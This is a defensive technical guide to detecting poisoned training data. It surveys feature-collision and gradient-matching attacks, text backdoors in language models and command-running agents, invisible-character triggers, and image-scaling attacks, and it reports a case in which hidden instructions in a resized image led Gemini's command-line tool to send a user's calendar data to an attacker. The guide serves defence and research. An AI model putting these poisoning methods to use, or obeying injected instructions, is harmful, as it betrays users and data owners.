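A curator can look for cloaking by requesting a sample of pages again, using an ordinary browser's user agent and an unrelated internet address, and comparing the two versions. Pages also differ because of news, advertisements and personalisation, so someone would have to review many harmless differences. A sample is also unlikely to include a site that supplies only a few hundred pages out of billions.

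### False pages that chatbots look up

Many reports of "poisoned" AI concern a chatbot that repeated false claims from a web page. Chatbots often retrieve pages that seem relevant before answering, either from the live web or from a stored index, and add their text to the user's question. This does not change the model's parameters, so it is not training data poisoning as defined here.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technology journalist who carried out a hoax in February 2026. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best tech reporters at eating hot dogs, which ranked the journalist first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and two Google services were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

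Despite the title of Schneier's post, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page rather than learning its claim in training. A day is too short for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. The chatbots' answers also changed after the page was edited. At first the chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke, but after the journalist added a line denying that it was satire, they seemed to treat it more seriously for a while. Training on the earlier version of the page could not have caused that change.

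The same explanation probably applies to a stunt reported in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members of a 46,000-follower Reddit group devoted to data poisoning got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on the pages the search has just found.

How quickly a false claim appears in a chatbot's answers is a good clue to whether it came from web search or training. If the chatbot repeats the claim with web search turned off, the model may have learned it in training. Deleting the page is a less reliable test. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler its own set of invented facts. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the answers to identify which crawler had supplied each chatbot. Some chatbots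 returned facts from stored copies, and taking a site offline did little to stop them once a crawler had indexed it.

Seiden and colleagues also found that many chatbots identify themselves as ordinary browsers when they fetch pages, and that many seem to rely on pages collected by search engines' crawlers. A site owner who serves false content only to the crawlers that AI companies declare would therefore miss some chatbot traffic. Serving the content to search engines too would reach more chatbots, but would risk showing it to people in search results.

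A false claim misleads a user equally whether it came from a web page or from the model's parameters. The operator can correct a retrieved claim more easily, by removing the page from the index or giving its source less weight. But if the page stays online, it may also end up in somebody's next training set, by which time it may appear alongside pages that correct it. A reader of Schneier's post asked the chatbot Grok about hot-dog-eating journalists on the day the post appeared, and reported that Grok described the championship as a deliberate fake and cited the press coverage. If a lie attracts no attention, a curator would collect it without any pages that correct it.

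## Inspecting samples whose changes people cannot see

Anyone who opens a swapped photograph or a vandalised article has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. Other poisoned samples look normal. For example, an attacker can take a picture of a frog labelled "frog" and make thousands of its pixels very slightly too bright or too dark. A client who inspects data before training needs to know which kinds of poison a reviewer can recognise, because checking more samples won't reveal the other kinds.

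### What "imperceptible" means in practice

A colour photograph stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel. Researchers usually call a change imperceptible if no number changes by more than a small bound ε, often 8 or 16. With a bound of 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

Such small changes can matter because a network adds up many values. Suppose one of its internal measurements is a weighted sum of the 150,000 values in a picture, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If each value randomly rises or falls by 2, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 8. If an attacker instead picks the sign of each change to match its weight, the sum moves by 3,000.

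The pixel bound is only a rough guide to what people notice. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Impart* that distortions are easier to see near edges than in textured areas, and that changes to green stand out most. Their attack instead limits a measure of perceived colour difference. Its pictures differ from the originals by about 2.4 brightness levels per value on average, compared with about 5 for earlier attacks (converted from their signal-to-noise ratios). But unlike clean-label poisoning, where the labels must be correct, this attack also changes the labels, so a reviewer who checks them would still catch it.

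Some attacks described as clean-label make changes that people can easily see. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated several of them in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. One attack, which had no fixed limit on pixel changes, turned a cat into an unrecognisable smear. Another, which allowed pixel changes of up to 25.5, covered an aeroplane in noise.

In an image, an attacker can brighten a pixel too slightly for people to notice, but in text, readers can see when one letter replaces another. To go unnoticed, poisoned text therefore has to read normally or use characters that are invisible on screen or look like other characters.

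A careful reviewer can catch wrong labels, pasted patches, heavy noise and gibberish. Small pixel changes are harder to catch, especially because the reviewer seldom has the original picture to compare.

### Feature collision

Training an image network from scratch takes a lot of data, so many clients use transfer learning, in which they download a trained network and retrain only its last layer on their own pictures. The frozen layers convert each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between the classes in this feature space.

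Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to exploit this arrangement. The attacker picks a target t, say a particular photograph of a fish that the model should call a dog, and a base picture b, an ordinary photograph of a dog. The attacker then solves

choose x to minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where φ(x) is the list of features that the frozen layers produce for a picture x. The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between them.

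The altered image still looks like a dog, so a reviewer labels it "dog". Because its features lie among those of fish images, training shifts the last layer's decision boundary to put it on the dog side. The target fish image, which has nearly the same features, usually ends up on that side too, without the attacker having to alter it.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a frozen network, InceptionV3, with 900 training pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. For each of 1,099 targets, they added one poisoned picture, trained the last layer and checked how the network classified the target. The attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel value to at most 2.

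The conditions were unusually good for the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success in transfer learning.

A single poisoned picture failed when researchers retrained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10. The early layers adjusted until the picture's features moved back to those of its labelled class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, they blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into many different base pictures before optimising them. Using 50 of these pictures, they made the model classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The faint copy is hard to see in CIFAR-10's tiny pictures but would probably be easier to see in a large photograph.

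### Gradient matching

An attacker could teach the model the wrong answer directly by adding the target picture to the training data with the wrong label, but a reviewer would notice the label. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead looked for correctly labelled pictures that change the model's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

Let g be the gradient that the target t would contribute to the training update if it carried the attacker's label y*, and let h be the sum of the gradients from the poisoned pictures:

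g = ∇ℓ( f(t; θ), y* )

h = Σ ∇ℓ( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The attacker chooses the pixel changes δᵢ, none larger than ε, to minimise

1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ · ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack matches only their direction because their size varies enormously during training.

The attacker proceeds as follows.

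1. Take a network that somebody has already trained on clean data, and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Choose some pictures from the class y* and add random changes within the bound.
3. Randomly shift, crop or flip the pictures, as the victim's data loader might.
4. Compute the mismatch between the gradients, adjust the changes to reduce it, and cut back any that exceed the bound.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds. Do the whole thing eight times from different random changes and keep the best set.

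Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay roughly aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step also lowers the loss for the attacker's wrong answer. The attack aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, while the victim's parameters keep changing. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the alignment lasts, and it did last in the poisoned training run that the researchers measured.

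They then poisoned ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures. They altered 0.05% of the pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8, and networks trained from scratch on the poisoned dataset misclassified the chosen target 80% of the time. Poisoning the dataset took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimate that the best earlier method would have taken more than 500 days.

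They also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model they could not inspect. They changed 0.1% of the pictures, altering each pixel value by up to 32. The attacker's label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs but came first in only one. The test used a single target, and the larger changes would be easier to see.

### Why success rates fall, and what later attacks recovered

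Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that published success rates depended on convenient test conditions. They first reproduced the original results, including a 92% success rate for feature collision with an already trained network. When they used a more common training method and data augmentation, that rate fell to 51%.

They then tested several attacks under the same rules, with no pixel value changing by more than 8. For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 25 of 2,500 pictures. For training from scratch, they poisoned 500 pictures in CIFAR-10 and 250 in TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives success rates in per cent. The convex polytope and Bullseye attacks are later attacks related to feature collision.

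| Attack | Transfer learning, network known to attacker | Transfer learning, unknown network | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | 32 |

Two backdoor attacks that hide their triggers never exceeded 10% in any of these tests.

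Most feature collisions fail when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, because different networks compute different features. A poisoned picture of a dog may have nearly the same features as the target fish in one network and very different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack, which addresses this by optimising the poison against several networks at once. The attack also surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures in feature space, so that none of them has to match it exactly. As the table shows, this wasn't enough when attacks were tested under the same rules.

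A network trained from scratch is harder to attack with feature collision because its features are not fixed, so it can learn ones that separate the poisoned pictures from the target. Gradient matching works better against such a network because it is designed to influence the update to every layer.

Augmentation shifts or crops a picture, which can disrupt a careful pattern of pixel changes. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 16. The attack always succeeded when the victim didn't augment the pictures, but augmentation cut its success rate to 32.5%. Simulating augmentation while making the poison raised the rate to 91%. The attack was also weaker against types of network the poison wasn't designed on, but designing it on several types recovered much of the loss. Under Schwarzschild and colleagues' rules, poison designed on one type of network succeeded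 45% of the time against that type but only 8% against a different one, VGG11. Poison designed on three types together succeeded at least 35% of the time against each.

A client can make the attack harder, but not impossible, by augmenting pictures or keeping the choice of network private. Augmentation is still worthwhile because most clients already use it to improve accuracy.

These attacks are still limited because they aim at one exact picture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues merely mirrored the target, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. The attacks therefore threaten a system that will receive a known file more than a camera that photographs the same person from a different angle each day.

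These tests date from 2018 to 2021 and used classifiers that are small by current standards. They show which conditions matter, but their percentages are not estimates for current models.

### Text that never states the planted behaviour

A client might search a text collection for the behaviour it fears, such as a dangerous command or a false claim, but this works only if the poison contains that behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, neither of which appeared in the training data. They intended the technique for dataset owners who want to prove that someone trained a model on their text, but an attacker could use it for other purposes.

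Bouaziz and colleagues applied gradient matching to text. They looked for poisoned passages whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the secret prompt and response. Words can't be changed slightly the way pixel values can, so the researchers let each position in the passage hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They adjusted the weights gradually and then drew actual tokens from the mixtures.

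The models had up to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. With poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens, the largest model showed the secret association so clearly that the odds of a coincidence were about 1 in 10⁵⁵. This figure measures how certain an owner can be that a model trained on the poisoned text. The test counted how often the right token appeared among the model's most likely next tokens, for example the top 20, so a model could pass without ever giving the full secret response in ordinary use.

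Indirect poison of this kind can evade a search for the planted behaviour, but so far it has been easy to see. One sample begins "In leveledbecca, firewood" and continues with jumbled words and broken punctuation. A standard quality classifier rated every poisoned passage as low quality, so a client who runs such a filter would remove them. The researchers also had to know the victim's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They did not test whether the association survives later training.

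By contrast, the documents that Hu and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in command-running agents read normally but openly state the planted rule. A reviewer who understands system administration might question an instruction to download and run a script, but one checking for fluent, relevant text would probably accept it, because real installation guides contain similar commands.

Such documents contain little that a quality filter could use to detect them. To make them varied, Hu and colleagues had a language model write about 500 topics in each of 20 technical areas, in 50 styles. The backdoor succeeded 92.0% of the time on file paths that never appeared in the poison, compared with 92.2% on paths that did. A blocklist of the paths in a discovered batch would therefore have missed other paths that trigger the backdoor.

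However, every document pointed to the attacker's download address. A client could count how often each command and web address appears across unrelated sources, and investigate addresses that are common in the data but belong to no known project. Hu and colleagues did not test this check. The check would be less useful against a few hundred documents than against the half a million in their main experiment, and an attacker could spread the instructions over many addresses.

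### Characters that readers cannot see or tell apart

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file and found 130 that were invisible in all three. The researchers warn that some of the 130 may be visible in other programs.

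Invisible characters can carry whole messages. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One writes each character as eight binary digits, using one invisible character for 0 and another for 1, so the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" become 96 invisible ones. The other replaces each ordinary character with a matching invisible "tag" character. The paper studies instructions hidden in prompts, but it notes that tokenizers keep tag characters as distinct tokens. If a client leaves them in training text, a model can therefore learn from them, and an attacker could use a short invisible sequence as a trigger.

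The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different character code, so a tokenizer may split a familiar word into rare pieces. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested how such look-alikes affect a classifier designed to detect AI-written text. The classifier detected every unaltered sample, but only 59% after the researchers replaced 20% of the characters, about 60 per text. Filters for poisoned or low-quality text often use similar classifiers, so they may have the same weakness.

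Clients often try to clean up such text with Unicode normalisation. As *Data interference* (2025) explains, normalisation combines or splits characters that the standard treats as equivalent, such as an "é" stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. It doesn't merge lookalike Latin and Cyrillic letters, because they are different letters, and it leaves many invisible characters in place. The client also needs a list of invisible characters and a check for words that mix alphabets.

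Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses one to keep adjacent letters from joining, and many emoji use another to combine several symbols into one. A safer rule is to allow each character only where its language or script needs it, and send other cases to a reviewer.

The client should apply the same cleaning to the deployed model's inputs. Hu and colleagues' rare-punctuation trigger was a run of ten half-width Asian full stops, which the stronger forms of normalisation turn into ordinary Chinese full stops. If the client normalises both the training text and the prompts, the trigger still works, and anybody can now set it off by typing ten Chinese full stops. Normalising only the training text would stop the original trigger from matching what the model learned, but it isn't a sensible defence because mismatched processing usually lowers quality.

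### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists make imperceptible changes to their own work to stop others from training models on it. The best-known tools for this are Glaze and Nightshade, which are free and come from the University of Chicago. Both essentially use feature collision.

Glaze protects an artist's style from anyone who fine-tunes an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it first makes a copy of the picture in a different style, then alters the original so that its features move towards those of the copy. A person still sees the artist's style, while the generator learns a style closer to the copy's. *StyleGuard* (2025), a paper on a newer protection, points out that Glaze limits how much the picture changes by a measure of visual similarity, instead of limiting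 the change in each pixel.

Nightshade aims to damage the generator for everybody. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pictures that look like cars and have captions about cars, but have features resembling those of cows. The paper reports that 50 of these were likely to make Stable Diffusion's SDXL model draw a cow when a user asked for a car. The same kind of attack took 500 to 1,000 ordinary mislabelled pictures.

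Shan and colleagues offer two reasons why so few poisoned pictures are enough. First, a huge dataset contains relatively little about any one subject. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures. Yet 100 poisoned pictures would be only one for every 2,400 in a set of 240,000, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. Second, clean pictures of a subject vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the attacker designs the poisoned pictures to push the model in the same direction.

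The evidence that these protections last is weak. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned one generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected ones. Paid reviewers compared the results, so a score of 50% would mean protection made no difference.

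With Glaze, imitations based on protected pictures won 30% of the comparisons even though the researchers had not tried to remove the protection and had only used a different fine-tuning program from the one in Glaze's own tests. Adding a little random noise to the protected pictures and then running them through a standard program for enlarging images raised the median score above 40% for all three tools. The reviewers were not artists, who might have been stricter, but the researchers argue that the opinion of ordinary buyers matters too.

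The Glaze team released version 2.1 to counter these removal methods and said that the methods reduce image quality. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results in removing version 2.1's protection. Glaze keeps some of its effect after compression and moderate resizing, so a client's routine processing may not remove it.

Nightshade has also been defeated. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system on publicly available examples of protected pictures. According to the University of Cambridge, it detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary models that redraw an existing picture can defeat such schemes, so no special system is needed.

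Hönig and colleagues argue that artists will always be at a disadvantage because they have to act first. Once somebody has downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't update its protection, but opponents can keep trying new ways to remove it. A client defending against poison also acts second but, unlike the artists' opponents, usually doesn't know which samples are altered. The opponents often also know which tool the artist used, and they can run it to produce as many examples as they need.

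A client who detects Glaze or Nightshade in a picture can leave it out of the training data. This removes the risk and respects the artist's wishes, which cleaning and using the picture would ignore.

### An inspection procedure

The client should first group the data by who could have supplied or altered it, then sample each group separately. A small source needs its own sample because a random draw from the whole dataset would almost never include it. If a source supplied 1,000 pictures and 50 are poisoned, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned picture. Whether the reviewer recognises that picture as poisoned depends on the type of poison.

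Reviewers should label pictures without seeing the existing labels, and the client should then compare the two sets of labels. Reviewers should also look at each picture at the size the model will receive, because resizing can change what some pictures show. For text, reviewers need a display that marks invisible characters and letters from unexpected alphabets. They also need enough knowledge of the subject to question a fluent but odd instruction.

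Automated checks can cover the whole dataset. The character scan should run before any classifier, since look-alike letters can mislead the classifier.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted earlier copy | Any change since that copy | Poison already in the copy, and samples without one |
| Character scan | Invisible characters and words that mix alphabets | Triggers made of ordinary words |
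| Quality classifier | Gibberish, including the passages that Bouaziz and colleagues made | Fluent documents like those of Hu and colleagues |
| Count of repeated commands and addresses | One instruction repeated across unrelated sources | Rare or varied instructions, and behaviour with no fixed wording |
| Detector for known protection tools | Glaze, Nightshade and similar changes | Changes made with an unpublished method |
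| Comparison of each label with those of samples that have similar features | Feature collision | Gradient matching |

If the client has a trusted copy of a picture, it can subtract one version from the other and multiply the difference by ten. A change of 8 in a pixel value then becomes 80, which is easy to see. Compression also creates differences, so the client would have to decide which ones need an explanation.

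The last check in the table needs an already trained network. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposed it because a poisoned picture of a dog with the features of a fish has mostly pictures of fish as neighbours. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisoned pictures were spread out like clean ones, so filters of this kind did little better than guessing.

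Differentially private training, which limits how much any one sample can affect the model and adds noise to the updates, did reduce the attack's success. But getting success below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, which few clients could accept. The client may do better to use fewer pictures from sources that outsiders can write to than to rely on inspection.

When a check finds poisoned samples, the client should set aside everything from the same source until somebody has explained how the poison got there. The check may have caught only the samples that were easiest to detect.

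## Checking how images are resized before training

People who review a picture usually open the stored file, but the model trains on a smaller copy. Many image networks accept only one input size, such as 224×224 pixels, so software shrinks every picture to that size during preprocessing or loading. An attacker can prepare a file that shows one picture at full size and a different one after shrinking, so a reviewer could approve a picture of a sheep without seeing the wolf that the model trains on.

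Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced these image-scaling attacks in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). Their attacks succeeded against the default resizing methods in three machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They suggested that somebody could poison public datasets this way, but had no evidence that anyone had.

### How one file can hold two pictures

Suppose a client shrinks a picture from 1120×1120 to 224×224 pixels. Each pixel in the small copy stands for a 5×5 block of pixels in the original. The simplest resizing method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 24. The small copy therefore depends on only 50,176 of the original's 1,254,400 pixels, or 4%.

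An attacker can write the pixels of a 224×224 picture of a wolf into a larger picture of a sheep, at the 50,176 positions that nearest-neighbour resizing keeps. The resized image is then exactly the wolf picture. At full size, the other 96% of the pixels still show the sheep, and the altered ones look like fine, scattered dots. The dots are hard to notice if the two pictures have similar brightness, but hiding a black picture in a white one would leave visible specks.

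Other methods calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Quiring, Klein and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020) that the share of pixels that affect the result, r, has an upper limit:

r ≤ (σ / β)²

Here β is the ratio between the old and new widths, and σ is the width of the window of pixels the method averages. The formula assumes both values are the same vertically. Nearest-neighbour has a window one pixel wide, so at a ratio of 5 the limit is 1/25. The share shrinks with the square of the ratio, so an attacker can make the attack easier by supplying a larger picture.

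The table applies this formula to a reduction from 1000×1000 to 224×224, using the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in three common libraries in 2019 and 2020. Each figure is the largest share of the original pixels that can affect the resized image.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Bilinear | 20% | 20% | all |
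| Bicubic | 80% | 80% | all |
| Lanczos | all | not offered | all |
| Area | all | all | all |

Pillow does better because it widens the window as the ratio grows, while OpenCV and TensorFlow keep it fixed for every method except area.

The figures for OpenCV and TensorFlow are too high for some picture sizes. When the ratio is an odd whole number, OpenCV centres its window exactly on one pixel and gives the neighbours no weight, so bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos resizing copy single pixels, as nearest-neighbour does. In TensorFlow, bilinear and bicubic resizing did this at every whole-number ratio. An attacker who submits a 1120×1120 picture can therefore reduce the share of pixels that affect the result to 4%, even if the client chose bicubic.

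### What the attacker has to achieve and know

The attack has to meet two conditions. The altered file must look like the original picture S, and its reduced version must look like the hidden picture T. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that does both:

choose Δ to minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

The altered pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 255. For nearest-neighbour, the attacker can just copy the wolf's pixels into place. For the other methods, common libraries shrink a picture in one direction and then the other. Resizing is therefore two matrix multiplications, and the attacker can use standard optimisation software to solve the problem one row or column at a time.

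The formula doesn't include the model because a scaling attack takes effect during resizing, before any network receives the picture. Unlike feature collision, the attack therefore doesn't depend on which network the victim uses. The attacker needs to know only the final size and the resizing method.

Those settings are fairly easy to guess. Xiao and colleagues inferred them for image-recognition services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. They considered 100 sizes, two libraries and three methods, and each picture they sent tested four combinations, so 150 pictures covered all 600. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 unrelated pictures. Three of the services labelled every one as a sheep or goat, and Microsoft's tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with over 90% confidence.

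Somebody who poisons training data usually can't run such a test, because the client may not build its pipeline until months later. An insider can look up the image size and resizing method, but an outsider has to guess popular ones. Even a correct guess usually fails if the client crops pictures before shrinking them, because cropping moves the positions that the resizing method reads. Lossy compression can also damage the hidden picture.

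### Hiding triggers and overlays in training data

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested whether poison still works when a scaling attack hides it. They enlarged CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel images to 256×256 so that the images could be scaled down before training. The network trained on 40,000 images, which TensorFlow shrank back to 32×32 with its default bilinear method.

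In the first experiment, the trigger was a black square in the lower-left corner. Poisoning 5% of the training pictures made the backdoor work almost every time, and it worked just as well when the square was hidden until the pictures were resized. An attacker could hide the square in the training files and later stick a real one on a road sign, without having to manipulate the camera's picture.

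Poisoned pictures can still show signs of tampering when the trigger is hidden. The square left some unusual noise in the corner where it was hidden, though a reviewer in a hurry would probably miss it. The attack also relabelled the poisoned pictures as the attacker's chosen class, so a reviewer who checked labels would still find a frog labelled "truck".

An attacker can keep a poisoned image from looking mislabeled by hiding a whole picture in it that appears only when the image is resized. In *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification* (2024), Reif describes an experiment in which training pictures of one traffic sign become pictures of a different sign, with a trigger on it, when they are shrunk. The label matches the sign a reviewer sees at full size, but the model trains on the other sign.

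Quiring and Rieck's second experiment used clean-label poisoning. Like Shafahi and colleagues, they blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into pictures of the class they wanted the model to choose. The scaling attack made this overlay invisible in the stored files, even on close inspection, and reduced the success rate only slightly across 50 pairs of classes. The overlay was easier to hide than the black square because it changes the whole picture only weakly.

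### Resizing methods that block the attack

The most direct defence is to give every pixel the same weight, as area resizing does by averaging each block. If an attacker turns one pixel black (0) in a block of 25 white pixels (255), the average falls only to 244.8, which still looks white. To lower a block's average from 200 to 100, the attacker has to black out half of its pixels, and the hidden picture starts to show at full size.

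Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area resizing and tested them on photographs from ImageNet. Both made the network recognise the hidden picture every time, but the hidden picture was also visible in every full-size file. One attack was designed to alter as few pixels as possible, but it still changed about half of them in most pictures. Choosing an original that already resembled the hidden picture didn't help enough.

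Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods also resisted attacks well. In a study with 36 people, participants always noticed the hidden picture in files made to fool these two methods. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed most of the attacks once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. When an attack on Pillow limited its changes to make them less visible, resizing almost never produced the hidden picture.

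Area resizing can blur fine detail, and it leaves faint traces of the attack that sometimes cause the network to misclassify the picture. A client who needs to keep another method can repair the picture first:

1. Work out which pixels the resizing method will read.
2. Around each of them, take a window twice as wide and twice as high as the ratio. At a ratio of 5, this is 10×10 pixels.
3. Leave out the other pixels in the window that the method will read, since the attacker may have altered those too.
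4. Replace the pixel with the median of the rest, then resize as usual.

The attacker now has to alter about half of each window to control its median. In the tests, this repair stopped every existing attack. It restored the network's original answer for at least 99.6% of the attacked pictures and left the answer unchanged for about 99% of clean ones. Attackers who knew about the repair had to change so many pixels that the tampering became obvious. The repair takes longer than simple resizing, but far less time than running the picture through the network used in the tests.

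### Detecting altered files

A client who blocks the attack may never learn that somebody tried it, and may keep using other data from the same source. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared ways of finding the altered files.

Some checks look for the regular spacing of the altered pixels. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, and the evenly spaced alterations produce sharp peaks at frequencies that the client can calculate from the old and new sizes. The peak-spectrum check measures how strong the picture is at those frequencies, while the peak-distance check measures how close the strongest peaks are to them. Other checks compare the picture with a copy that has gone through the median repair or been shrunk and enlarged again.

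The researchers used 585 attacked and 585 clean photographs for each of seven combinations of library and method. They used half of the photographs to tune each check so that it flagged about 1% of clean ones, then tested it on the other half. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, where 50 is no better than guessing.

| Check | Whole picture replaced | 30% overlay | Small trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
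| Peak distance | 100 | 99.7 | 81.0 |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9 | 99.7 | 89.8 |
| Comparison with median repair | 99.8 | 93.5 | 50.2 |
| Comparison of brightness histograms after shrinking and enlarging | 98.9 | 92.5 | 50.4 |
| Comparison of the read pixels, patch by patch | 96.5 | 60 or less | 76.4 |

Despite its 89.8% accuracy on small triggers, the peak-spectrum check would flag far more clean pictures than poisoned ones in practice. It wrongly flagged 1.1% of clean pictures in the test, so an accuracy of 89.8% means it missed about one trigger in five. In a collection of a million pictures with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag about 200 of the poisoned pictures and more than 10,000 clean ones. A majority vote among four checks found 73% of the triggers and flagged no clean pictures, but the test included fewer than 300 different clean pictures, so the true rate of false alarms could be close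 to 1%.

Attackers who know about the frequency checks can evade them. When the researchers weakened the frequencies that reveal an attack to 40% of their strength, the peak-spectrum check's accuracy on hidden triggers fell from 87% to 65%, and the backdoor worked as often as before. Adding false peaks made the peak-distance check no more accurate than guessing on whole-picture attacks. The pictures with false peaks lost some brightness and contrast, but 98% of the attacks still succeeded.

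The comparison checks should be harder to evade when the attacker replaces the whole picture, because the median repair had already withstood attackers who adapted. Only the patch-by-patch versions work for small triggers, and the researchers note that an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches, but they didn't test this. A client worried about hidden triggers should therefore change the resizing method first and use detection as an extra check.

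### Newer attacks on multimodal models

Recent work has turned to models that accept both pictures and text. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that fixed input sizes are less common in newer systems, but the software around a model may still shrink large pictures. In one test, its researchers hid written instructions in a picture and gave the picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool. After the tool shrank it, the model followed the instructions and sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's address. The tool's settings let it do this without asking the user.

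*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) adjusted such pictures automatically according to the model's replies. It reports a success rate of 84.5% in its summary and 87 to 91% in its results. Both come from only 20 pictures and one model, so the exact figure means little.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, describe an attack that area resizing doesn't stop. They used an image generator to blend letter shapes into textures such as leaves or woven cloth. Models usually failed to read the text at 512×512 pixels but could often read it after the picture was shrunk to 64×64. The letters are part of the picture's broad pattern of light and dark, so averaging pixels doesn't remove them. In a separate test of defences, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67% with either area resizing or a median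 filter.

The attack depends on shrinking images to a very small size. Across four commercial models, its average success rate fell from 59% at 64×64 pixels to 18% at 128×128 and 7% at 224×224. Comparing a model's outputs for the same picture at several sizes was a better defence than changing the resizing method. This check cut the success rate from 61% to 24% and rejected none of 70 clean pictures, but it had to process each picture ten times.

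All three studies tested attacks on finished models, so they don't show what such pictures would do as training data. The findings matter most to a client who trains on very small thumbnails, because area resizing alone would not remove text hidden this way.

### Auditing a pipeline

The client should first list every step that changes a picture's size, with the library, its version, the resizing method, and the sizes before and after. Some steps are easy to overlook, since a download tool may shrink pictures as it saves them, and Xiao and colleagues found sample programs that resized pictures without an explicit instruction in the code. If no setting specifies a method, the library uses its default, which may have changed since the versions in the table above.

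The name of the method isn't enough, because libraries implement the same method differently. A simple test shows what the installed version does:

1. Create a picture five times as wide and high as the step's output, with each pixel randomly black (0) or white (255). For an output of 224×224, this means 1120×1120. A ratio of 5 is useful because it exposes the fault that makes some methods copy single pixels.
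2. Run the picture through the client's own resizing code and calculate the standard deviation of the resulting pixel values.
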